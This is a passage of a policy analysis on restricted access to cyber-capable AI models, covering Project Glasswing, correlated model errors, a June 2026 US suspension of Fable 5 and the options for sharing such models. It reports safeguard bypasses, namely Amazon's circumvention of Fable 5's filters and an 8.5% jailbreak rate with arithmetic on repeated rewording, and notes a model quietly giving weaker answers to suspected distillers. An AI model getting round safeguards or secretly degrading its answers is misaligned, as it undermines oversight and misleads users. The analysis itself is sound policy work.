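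This harm arises when the algorithm is only somewhat better than the firms' own judgement. A perfect algorithm would give them A and B, the best possible result. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market.

Finding the same flaw twice helps nobody, just as two firms cannot both hire the same candidate. Suppose two teams check the same encryption library and each has time to confirm one flaw. If they use the same model, both will probably start with the same flaw, as the duplicate reports to the Linux kernel's maintainers suggest. The teams are then worse off than the hiring firms, because a firm can see that a candidate has been hired and choose another, while a team may spend its time confirming a flaw the other team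 has already confirmed.

Relying on the same model matters less when that model is far ahead of the others. In April, Mythos Preview was so much better at writing exploits than Anthropic's previous model that sharing it was almost certainly better than leaving members with older tools. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly matched it on AISI's expert tasks. After that, two members would probably have found more flaws between them by using different models.

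### How often models make the same mistakes

Using different models helps only if they fail on different things. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On 14,042 four-choice questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random picks among the wrong answers. On another set of questions, most with ten choices, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random picks.

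Models from the same company shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. If this trend holds for security work, the models best at finding flaws will also be the most alike in which flaws they miss.

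The 60% counts how often two models that have both failed give the same wrong answer. It doesn't measure shared blind spots, because a tool that overlooks a flaw gives no answer at all. The number of questions that every model fails is a closer comparison. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. If their errors had been independent, there would almost never have been a question that all 37 missed, even if each model got 70% of the questions wrong. However, some of the 160 were missed because of faults in the test, not in the models.

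Kim and colleagues also used 20 models to rate CVs, then simulated firms that each chose a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had judged independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by every firm. With the models, about 20% were. Some of those applicants were no doubt poor matches, since all the firms were filling the same job, but the gap is too large for that to explain it fully.

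Each additional model therefore adds less benefit. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites *Nine judges, two effective votes*, a study of AI models that grade other models' answers. By the standard formula, nine judges are equivalent to two independent ones when the correlation between any two is about 0.44.

There is much less direct evidence about software flaws. In June 2026 Amazon's researchers got Fable 5, Anthropic's public model, to find several flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

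Anthropic stood to benefit from this result because it was trying to get an export ban lifted. It had also described the flaws as simple and already known. Semgrep's test of two showpiece flaws suggested the opposite. Both results fit a pattern in which models find many of the same easy flaws but overlap much less on hard ones.

Contests could be a better measure. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year AI Cyber Challenge in which rival automated systems found and patched flaws in real open-source projects. It ended in August 2025, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). When several systems search the same code, the number of flaws that only one of them finds directly measures how much another searcher adds.

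### What two tools miss together

Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of flaws that two tools miss, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and, for equally good tools, 1 when they are identical. The share that both tools miss is:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Suppose some software has 1,000 flaws and each tool misses 30% of them.

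| Correlation | Flaws that both tools miss | Flaws that only the second tool finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 210 |
| 0.2 | 132 | 168 |
| 0.44 | 182 | 118 |
| 0.8 | 258 | 42 |
| 1 | 300 | 0 |

If defenders have both tools, the middle column shows how many flaws stay in the code. At a correlation of 0.44, about twice as many flaws survive as with independent tools. A weaker second tool that misses half of all flaws would leave 150 if its misses were unrelated to the first tool's. It would therefore be a better choice than a second strong tool whose correlation with the first is above about 0.29. Conventional scanners and human reviewers may therefore be worth keeping even after a model outperforms them.

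If an attacker has the second tool, the last column matters more, because it gives the number of flaws that the attacker can find and the defenders have missed. High correlation then helps the defenders, since at 0.8 the attacker finds only 42 such flaws, compared with 210 if the tools were independent. So if AI models tend to miss the same flaws, a second model is a poor check on the first, but a head start for the defenders works better.

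Shared blind spots are most dangerous when attackers search differently from the defenders, for example with skilled people or a much newer model. An attacker who learns what kind of flaw the defenders' model overlooks can look for it in every member's products. Firms with entirely different software then share a weakness, which is the correlated failure that diversity is supposed to prevent. Nobody has measured how large this weakness is for flaw-finding, but a programme could do so fairly cheaply by having an unrelated team check a sample of the code its members have already searched.

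### The suspension of June 2026

Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior US officials on 11 June that the company's researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to some Glasswing partners two days earlier. Amazon was a founding member of Project Glasswing and sold Anthropic's models through its cloud. Nolan reports that it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative, though Politico's source said the government had asked for Amazon's opinion.

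Anthropic and the White House disagree about what happened next. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that the bypass was narrow. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group was already using the bypass, but it was unclear what evidence they had.

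The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A source told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that fast, so it switched off both models for everyone. Customers who used them through other companies' clouds lost access at the same time.

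The order also stopped the rollout of Mythos 5 to Glasswing members, but it did not name the older Mythos Preview. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that some members could still use the preview, including Dragos, which protects industrial systems. Members were at first unsure which models the order covered. The Next Web reported that the EU agency ENISA had received its invitation around the start of June, after European finance ministers and the European Central Bank had pressed for access for weeks. ENISA then learned that it could not have access. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* concluded that the export rule, not merit, determined who kept access.

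The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*), all of them American (Chatham House, 2026, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*). The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and public access resumed the next day.

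| Users | 12 to 26 June | 26 to 30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | Older models only | Older models only | Fable 5 |
| Approved US organisations | Mythos Preview for some | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 |
| Foreign Glasswing members | ENISA shut out, others unclear | No Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 subject to talks with the US government |

Anthropic accepted or offered several conditions. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It promised the government early access to future models whose abilities matter for national security, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint testing. It agreed to take part in a federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities.

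Anthropic started drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how serious a bypass is. The draft rates a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first criterion, because weaker models on the market could do the same things. A scale like this might have prevented the shutdown if the government had accepted Anthropic's evidence.

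### What defenders lost

On 14 June more than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Google and Adobe, asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that it had taken "the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said the order further shortened the already shrinking time for building defences. She also warned that security teams rely on staff who aren't US citizens, so a ban by nationality would split those teams and slow patching.

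These complaints are about lost time and uncertainty, and none identifies a patch that came late. The loss was probably small. Approved US members went without Mythos 5 for two weeks. Even if all repairs had stopped, cutting half a month from a six-month head start would have lowered the share of flaws fixed from 86% to 84% for a fast vendor and from 22% to 20% for a volunteer project. But members could keep patching flaws they had already found, some still had Mythos Preview, and everyone could use Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

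The organisations that had joined on 2 June probably lost more, since they had little time to build up a list of flaws to work through. Foreign members also waited longer than American ones. The public's loss was mostly of another kind. Nolan reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable.

A suspension could do far more damage at a worse time. The fortnight in June 2026 was quieter for attacks than defenders had feared, but a government is most likely to switch off a model during a security scare, when defenders also need it most. If attackers had been using a bypass to break into companies, the order would have taken the model away from the people trying to find and close the holes. The average length of such outages is therefore a poor guide to the harm from the worst one.

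### Access that a government can withdraw

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, argue that the suspension demonstrated a risk that had been theoretical. Governments had restricted exports of chips and model weights before, but had never used export controls to restrict access to a running model. The US acted without published criteria and at first without exempting allies. A bank can prepare for a supplier's breakdown with a contract or an on-call engineer, but neither helps when a legal order forbids the supplier from restoring the service.

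They point to three features that set this apart from ordinary supplier risk:

- The order took effect faster than any customer could buy a replacement.
- The US could restore access selectively, which lets it ask for political concessions in return.
- Attackers kept nearly equal capability, since they could download open-weight models or misuse closed ones through ordinary commercial accounts, so a country could lose its defensive tools while facing the same attacks as before.

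Satellite navigation is the closest precedent for relying on a single supplier. The US used to degrade the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, an ally, still built its own system, Galileo, because it couldn't fully rely on American assurances.

Most countries can't copy that solution for AI. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the US and China control about 90% of the computing power for the leading models, and that a single large training run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. They therefore recommend several cheaper layers of protection.

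| Layer | What a country would do | Cost or main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees | Negotiate published criteria, notice and exemptions for allies | A government can break a promise in a crisis |
| Domestic computing | Run models at home for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Open-weight fallback | Store the weights locally and practise switching to them | Usually less capable than the best closed models |
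| Pooling | Share computing with other countries | Members must agree on who gets priority |
| Skills | Train people to test, adapt and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Basic security | Patch, protect logins and monitor networks | Slow, but needs no AI supplier |

Woodward and Rogoyski accept that June may be an aberration, but they expect governments to reuse a tool that has worked once. Anthropic opened Mythos models to individuals in October, which suggests that the government did not want a permanent ban, but it still reviews every application for the most powerful tier.

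A second American supplier protects a customer less than it seems to, because the US government can restrict both suppliers' newest models in the same week. If each supplier's model were unavailable for 19 days a year, about 5% of the time, and the outages were independent, a customer would be without both for about one day a year. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners in late June, at the US government's request. Older models remained on sale, which limited the damage this time.

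Woodward and Rogoyski therefore prefer suppliers in different producer countries, which in practice means one American and one Chinese. Few Western banks would send the source code of their payment systems to a Chinese company. Running a downloaded Chinese model on their own computers avoids that problem, though the model could still contain weaknesses its developer deliberately added. The hardware is also expensive, as Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3.

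Regulators could restrict the fallback too. In July the US was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A group including Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, all founding Glasswing members, replied that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Woodward and Rogoyski advise keeping a copy of the weights, since a government can shut down a download site as easily as a paid service.

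The open-weight fallback has improved since they described Kimi K3. Kimi K3.1 Pro has now matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks. A defender that lost the newest closed models in December 2026 but already had Kimi K3.1 Pro running would drop roughly to June's level, at least for that kind of work. Attackers can download the same model, so the defender would lose its head start but not fall behind. A defender with no weights, chips or trained staff would have nothing to switch to, and could easily take longer than 19 days to set up a replacement.

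## Organisations left outside, and the incentives of those inside

Most organisations had no early access in June 2026. Project Glasswing had about 200 members, while Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need tools of this kind. Even if the total is only 200,000, members made up about one in a thousand. Organisations outside the project benefit when a member repairs software they also use, but attackers may turn to them if members become too hard to break into.

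### Why firms spend too little on security

Part of the benefit of one firm's security goes to other firms, which don't pay for it. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, asked how this affects a firm's willingness to protect itself. In their main example, an airline that screens every bag it checks in can still load a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. Computer networks have a similar problem, because a hacker who gets into one unprotected machine can often reach the others from inside.

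In their two-firm example, an unprotected firm has a 20% chance of a loss that starts on its own premises and a 10% chance of passing a loss to the other firm. A loss costs 1,000. Protection costs 185 and stops only the losses that start at home. Each firm's expected cost is:

| | B protects itself | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A protects itself** | A 185, B 185 | A 285, B 200 |
| **A does not** | A 200, B 285 | A 280, B 280 |

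If B protects itself, A expects to pay 185 with protection and 200 without it, so A does better to protect itself too. If B doesn't, A expects to pay 285 with protection, because B can still infect it, and 280 without. So either both firms protect themselves or neither does, and each expects to pay 95 more if neither does.

If early access to a cyber-capable model cuts A's cost of protection from 185 to 175, A protects itself whatever B does. B then finds protection worthwhile even at 185, so helping A leads both firms to protect themselves.

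This is harder in a large network, where a break-in anywhere can reach everyone. Let c be the cost of protection, p the chance of a loss that starts at home, L the size of the loss, q the chance that an unprotected firm passes a loss on, and m the number of other firms still unprotected. By Kunreuther and Heal's reasoning, a firm protects itself only if:

$$c < pL(1-q)^m$$

Protection benefits a firm only if no other firm infects it. The probability of this is (1 − q)ᵐ, where m is the number of unprotected neighbours and q is the chance that each one infects the firm. With nine unprotected neighbours, the firm in the example would pay at most 77 for protection, and this amount falls towards zero as unprotected neighbours are added. If protection costs 150, seven of ten identical firms must buy it before the other three will.

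Firms are rarely identical, though, and Heal and Kunreuther (2003) worked out in *You Only Die Once* when investment by some firms tips different firms into investing too. A software vendor is an obvious candidate to tip its customers. Suppose an insecure vendor has a 30% chance of passing a loss to each customer, and customers pass no losses to each other. Each customer will then pay up to 140 for its own protection while the vendor is insecure, and up to 200 once the vendor is secure. If protection costs 150, customers will buy it only if the vendor is secure.

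One organisation's protection can also weaken another's incentive to protect itself. Kunreuther and Heal point out that people have less reason to get vaccinated when everyone around them already has. A customer might likewise neglect its own scanning because its vendor has the best AI. The vendor's early access probably encourages customers to do work that only they can do, such as protecting logins, and discourages them from doing work that the vendor could do for them.

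### The strongest defender or the weakest

*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) uses the walls of a city to distinguish three ways in which individual efforts combine to produce security. Defence is a total-effort problem if it depends on the builders' combined work, a weakest-link problem if attackers climb over the lowest point, and a best-shot problem if the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

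Suppose ten organisations share a system, and each loses $100 if the system fails. A unit of security effort costs nine of them $1. It costs the tenth $20, perhaps because it is a small hospital with no security staff. If each unit cuts the chance of failure to about 37% of what it was, an organisation stops adding effort when the chance of failure equals its cost per unit divided by $100. That is 1% for the nine and 20% for the tenth.

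| | Best shot | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 1% | 20% |
| Halve the nine's cost | 0.5% | 20% |
| Cut the tenth's cost to $5 | 1% | 5% |

The total-effort case gives the same figures as best shot, because in Varian's model the organisation with the most to gain per dollar does all the work and the others free ride. That organisation ignores the others' gains when it decides how much to spend. If the gains to all ten organisations were counted, the optimal chance of failure would be 0.1% rather than 1%. In the weakest-link case it would be about 3% rather than 20%, so the other nine would gain by paying for some of the hospital's security.

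Finding a flaw in shared software is close to a best-shot problem, because one capable searcher is enough. This supports giving the model to a few strong vendors first.

After a vendor fixes its software, hospitals, small banks and utilities still have to set up their own networks and replace their old machines. They are weakest links only where a break-in at one can spread to others. Other banks keep working when a small bank goes offline, but forged orders sent from it into a payment system can harm them. Hospitals in the same region are closer to a total-effort problem, since they can take each other's patients until too many close at once.

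Financial officials tend to describe the financial system as a weakest-link problem. IMF head Kristalina Georgieva said of gaps in poorer countries' defences, "If there is a big weakness, it will be utilized," according to The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos “can be used to destroy the financial system”*. The weakest-link description fits payment networks better than it fits separate banks.

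### Do attackers move on to weaker targets?

Kunreuther and Heal keep the chance of attack fixed, though they note that terrorists may respond to security measures. If large firms harden their systems, attackers may turn to everyone else, which economists call displacement. Similarly, a visible burglar alarm may just send the burglar next door. Kunreuther and Heal cite a study by Ayres and Levitt of LoJack, a hidden car tracker that helps protect even cars without one, because thieves can't tell which cars have it.

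Fixes to shared software do little to push attackers towards smaller organisations, because small customers get the same update as large ones and are exposed only if they don't install it. But the defences a bank builds into its own network protect only that bank, and attackers know which firms to avoid because Anthropic has published the names of its launch partners.

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a month on large firms, of which 2% succeed, and 100 on small firms, of which 10% succeed. Suppose also that a break-in at a large firm does 100 times as much harm as one at a small firm, and that early access halves the success rate against large firms.

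| | Large firms broken into | Small firms broken into | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 10 | 210 |
| After, attackers stay | 1 | 10 | 110 |
| After, half of them move to small firms | 0.5 | 15 | 65 |

Displacement raises the number of break-ins from 12 to 15.5 but cuts the harm by more than two thirds. Harm would rise instead only if at least 29% of break-ins at small firms also gave attackers a way into a large one. Displacement is therefore mainly a fairness problem, because small firms bear losses that large ones avoid. It becomes a systemic problem if many small firms share a supplier and fail together.

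There is little evidence that attackers are already moving to less-defended targets. In one of the ESRB's hypothetical scenarios, criminals with advanced models target smaller banks, other financial firms and cryptocurrency businesses because their defences are weaker. Several cryptocurrency businesses go bankrupt and the authorities have to wind up or rescue one bank, but the financial system keeps working. An IMF blog post republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, warns that attackers may target regions with weaker defences.

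The Exchange and SharePoint attacks on servers that customers ran themselves show that attackers exploit weaker systems, but not that stronger defences elsewhere pushed them to those systems. Spies are probably hard to divert to other targets, since a group that wants the commerce secretary's email can't get it by hacking a small bank. Ransomware gangs, which lock up a victim's data and demand payment, care much less who the victim is, so they are probably easier to divert.

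To tell whether attacks have shifted from members to non-members or risen overall, researchers would need break-in rates for both groups from before and after April 2026. Victims seldom publish such figures, and better open-weight models that appeared in the same months could also have affected the rates.

### Who had to wait

One of the three asymmetries the ESRB describes is between jurisdictions. At first, access went mainly to American institutions, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered its model to EU institutions. Later expansions reached some EU institutions, but not in every member state.

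Attackers also have an advantage over defenders because they don't have to test updates or wait for vendors. In Varian's model of an attacker and a defender, the side with the lower cost per dollar at stake wins, so cheaper attacks can change the outcome. Suppose defence costs a hospital 2 cents per dollar at stake, and an attack costs a gang 3 cents per dollar it hopes to gain. The hospital does just enough to make the gang give up. If AI halves the gang's cost to 1.5 cents, the gang keeps attacking and the hospital has to defend itself as hard as it can.

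The last divide is between richer and poorer institutions, because some security costs are the same for a small bank as for a large one. A security team that costs $2 million a year takes 0.02% of revenue at a bank that earns $10 billion, but 4% at one that earns $50 million. The ESRB suggests extending existing industry schemes so that institutions could respond together.

Some of the organisations that had to wait were large. The US Treasury was seeking access to Mythos Preview in April, after summoning the heads of Wall Street banks to discuss the model, according to Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic's Mythos model*. The Federal Reserve helped call that meeting, then went without the model for at least three months, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). Glasswing's own test was how many people depend on an organisation, and the Fed runs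 the Fedwire payment system, so it should have been among the first to get access. Relations between Anthropic and Washington were already bad because the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

British banks were still waiting for access to Anthropic's Mythos model at the end of May. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic was willing to share it but access had got "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration" (Milliken, 2026, *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*). In July, after the US had lifted its export controls, Bailey said the Bank was still discussing with Anthropic how access would work (Bank of England, 2026, *FSR press conference transcript July 2026*). His deputy, Sarah Breeden, wanted firms to share the vulnerabilities they found in open-source code so that everyone using it could patch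 them.

Nobody has traced an attack to these delays, but they did leave less time for repairs. If access arrives three months into a six-month head start, a bank that takes three months on average to fix a flaw will have fixed 63% of its flaws by the end of it, instead of 86%. That loss applies to software the bank wrote itself, since Microsoft and other members were already repairing much of the rest.

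Adrian and colleagues warn of a "global security divide" because developing economies rely on the same shared software as rich ones but have fewer defensive tools and weaker supervision. Their banks also buy more custom software from small vendors, which patch slowly, although custom software gives some protection because AI is less effective against it. The June expansion did little to close the gap. A report reproduced in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 countries, all friendly to the US, and only India is an emerging economy.

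Anthropic has since done more for American public bodies. In June it offered states and other agencies $100,000 in credits to join a group capped at 100 members, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026), about a twentieth of the average for the first Glasswing organisations. On 30 November it opened Mythos 5.2 to verified US public-sector security teams, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026). This narrows the gap between rich and poor institutions inside the US but widens the gap between the US and other countries.

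### Does early access bring in customers?

Customers who can't judge a supplier's security may treat its membership of Project Glasswing as a sign that it is secure. When Broadridge, which supplies technology to many financial firms, joined in June, its chief executive said publicly that this would help it stay ahead of threats, a claim that competitors without access couldn't make. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) reports that banks of all sizes had told US regulators they were worried about access.

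Large cloud providers also deliver the models. The US agencies admitted in November can use Mythos 5.2 through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government work. Access is simpler for an agency that already uses AWS, which gives other agencies a reason to move to AWS.

Customers don't seem to have moved to the three biggest cloud providers in large numbers so far, and those providers' combined market share has slipped slightly since late 2025. But companies sign cloud contracts for years, so two quarters are too short to show much. The ESRB worries more about whole countries losing business. If other countries restrict the EU's access to cyber-capable AI, non-EU banks could gain a competitive advantage, and doubts about European cyber defences could raise EU banks' borrowing costs.

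Madhavi Singh argued in the competition policy publication ProMarket that Project Glasswing could break US antitrust law in two ways. Competitors that exchange technical information may start to behave alike, and sharing information can be illegal even if nobody fixes prices. The group might also count as a concerted refusal to deal, in which competitors jointly shut out others. Members such as Google can secure their products before their rivals can. Courts can treat such a refusal as illegal without proof of harm.

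The concern about information sharing is reasonable, but more openness would ease it. Anthropic revised its confidentiality rules so that members could share findings with outside security teams, regulators and the public, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*. The refusal-to-deal argument looks weaker because Anthropic chooses the members itself, and one company's choice of customers is usually legal. It would be stronger if existing members had a say in who joined. Anthropic also admitted direct rivals, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. A small security company competing with both had the best grounds for complaint, at least until Anthropic opened its tiers to applicants in October.

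### Who answers for the choice

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, makes the broadest case against restriction in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). It argues that restriction concentrates control of AI in a few companies and US agencies while drawing money and attention away from patching. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, in 2027, which is seven times what Anthropic promised in Glasswing credits.

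The CISA cut would be damaging, but the Stimson Center doesn't show that restricting access caused it, and limiting who can use a model costs the government little. The Center's argument about power is stronger, because a developer that controls access can also control how good users' answers are without their knowing. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it gave weaker answers to users it suspected of distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's output) and didn't tell them. Anthropic apologised and made the change visible two days later.

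The Stimson Center and Anthropic both expect restriction to be temporary. In June, the Stimson Center predicted an open model with Mythos's abilities within a year, and Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived within five months. The Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first such model. Anthropic used a similar forecast to justify the programme, saying in June that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months and that defenders should use the time. The two disagree about whether restriction speeds up repairs in the meantime. Patches from Mozilla and other vendors support Anthropic's view that it does, but thousands of open-source flaws remain unpatched, which supports the Stimson Center's view.

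Another objection is that a company choosing the recipients makes political decisions it has no mandate to make. Two rival governments might each claim to defend the same country. An ally might stop being a democracy after it gets the model, or a powerful autocracy might demand what a smaller democracy already has. A rule such as "defenders of the common good go first" doesn't specify whose good counts. To an American company, the obvious defenders are the firms that American consumers rely on, but a citizen of a smaller country might choose its national cybersecurity agency.

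Anthropic says it selects partners on a more technical basis, describing them as organisations responsible for infrastructure that billions of people depend on. But choosing by the number of people affected favours large countries. A flaw that shut down every bank in Denmark would affect only about six million people, but could still cause the worst financial crisis in the country's history.

An international version of the independent body Anthropic has suggested looks unlikely. Georgieva said that no world cybersecurity organisation exists and that one is hard to imagine in the current political climate. Letting the US government decide who gets access wouldn't clearly make the decision more accountable, since officials cut off allied users in June without publishing any criteria.

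In *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* (Tech Policy Press), Scorah and Petras (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had originally brought in no civil society group, labour union or AI accountability organisation, and that many of the companies it chose profit from rapid AI development. They run an alliance of accountability groups, so they were partly asking for a place for their own field. They accept that Anthropic was right to warn others, and that one could argue a cybersecurity problem needed a cybersecurity response.

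That argument explains why a labour union didn't need to search code for flaws, but not why nobody outside the industry could examine how Anthropic chose members or handled those it turned down. The June expansion added hospitals, water companies and nonprofits that maintain software, which made the group more representative but gave nobody the job of overseeing it. Anthropic also said it would give priority to safety testers in later rounds. They could check what the model does, but they would need Anthropic's permission to use it, which would leave them badly placed to criticise who else gets access.

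## Other ways to share the capability, compared

Instead of giving access only to a small group of large firms, developers can vet thousands of defenders, sell everyone a model with safeguards, publish a model's weights, or scan customers' code and hand over only the results. A public body can also pass on access or findings. By December 2026 someone was running a version of each, often alongside a restricted programme.

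### Vetting thousands of defenders

OpenAI's verified programme began with members much like Project Glasswing's. Of 17 early participants that OpenAI named, eight were large financial companies and nine sold technology or security products. By September about 2,000 organisations had signed up to Daybreak, according to Cyber Daily, ten times as many as Glasswing had in June.

A wider programme can give each user only the permissions the job needs. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access in May. An ordinary customer who asked for an exploit for a published flaw got a refusal or a safer substitute. A verified defender got the exploit, which can be used to test whether a patch works, but filters still blocked requests to steal passwords, plant malware or attack other people's systems. Only a small group of approved testers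 could try an exploit on a live target.

More members mean more leaks. If each member has a 1% chance a year of leaking access, 2,000 members will produce about 20 leaks a year, so the risk depends largely on how long each leak lasts. If the developer closes a leaked account after two weeks, an average of 0.8 intruders have access at any time. If it takes six months, the average is 10. A developer that halves the time it takes to catch intruders can therefore double the membership without raising this average. Smaller members may well be more careless than large ones, which would raise all these figures.

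Some honest defenders would still fail the vetting, because Anthropic considers the laws where an applicant operates, the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. A bank in an authoritarian country might meet every technical requirement and still be turned down.

US government bodies have an easier route, because OpenAI promised in September to approve every verified one for Daybreak Blue at half price. The offer is less useful than it seems, because Blue members now face the same safeguards as the public on OpenAI's newest models.

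### Selling a guarded model to everyone

On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the general public, although it was its first model to reach the company's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. A model with that rating can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). To limit misuse, OpenAI relies on monitoring and on the model's refusals, which are broader for suspicious accounts.

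In OpenAI's tests, 8.5% of jailbreak requests to Astra got through. At that rate, an attacker who reworded a request ten times would succeed at least once 59% of the time, if the attempts were independent. But one answer rarely completes an attack, and repeated attempts give OpenAI a reason to flag the account. The danger is much greater if a wording that works once keeps working for every later step.

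Safeguards also hinder defenders, many of whom were meeting high refusal rates in August, according to Axios. Anthropic lets anyone use its public models to look for flaws in their own code, but its filters may interrupt attempts to prove a flaw is exploitable. Valsorda (2026), who maintains cryptography software, argued that anyone can now find possible flaws with a language model and that the bottleneck is working out which ones are real. If so, the filters slow defenders at the step where they are already slowest. Valsorda thinks attackers probably have the same bottleneck, which is a good reason to keep the filters and vet the defenders.

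### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor its use or ever recall it, but no supplier or government can take it away from defenders. Most small organisations couldn't afford the chips to run a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they could rent it from one hosting company and move to another if the first failed. Customers of a closed model can't do this if its developer withdraws it.

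A developer could also wait until rival open models had caught up before publishing its own. Attackers would then gain very little they couldn't already download.

### Returning findings instead of access

Since 21 August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans have been able to run Mythos 5 on their code, though they cannot chat with it. According to Anthropic, they choose a code repository, the model scans it, and they receive a list of flaws. Each entry has a type, ratings for severity and confidence, and a suggested fix, which a person must approve. Security companies can also apply to offer a managed service, in which their own staff run the model on a customer's systems and deliver a report or repaired code.

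This stops a customer from asking for an exploit, but a list of flaws is useful to attackers too. Someone with an account could copy an open-source project into a private repository and scan it. Anthropic intends the service for code that the customer owns, but ownership is hard to check when anyone can copy the code. Sending findings about open-source code to its maintainers first would reduce the danger.

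A scanning service suits a software company much better than a hospital. The hospital writes little code, and its main problems are old machines and updates it hasn't installed.

### A public clearinghouse

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. It also required federal agencies to widen state and local authorities' access to AI defensive tools and, by 1 August, to design a voluntary framework for developers to consult the government before releasing a model (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July. The officials behind it include the Treasury Secretary, the National Cyber Director and the heads of the NSA and CISA (Steptoe, 2026, *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination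 and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*).

Gold Eagle distributes findings rather than access to a model. Reports arrive through VINCE, a system run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software and analysts there remove duplicates, check and rank the reports, and pass on the ones that need national coordination. WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* says the group, which shares security information among water utilities, takes part and will pass relevant warnings to its members. A small utility could benefit from these warnings without passing a developer's vetting.

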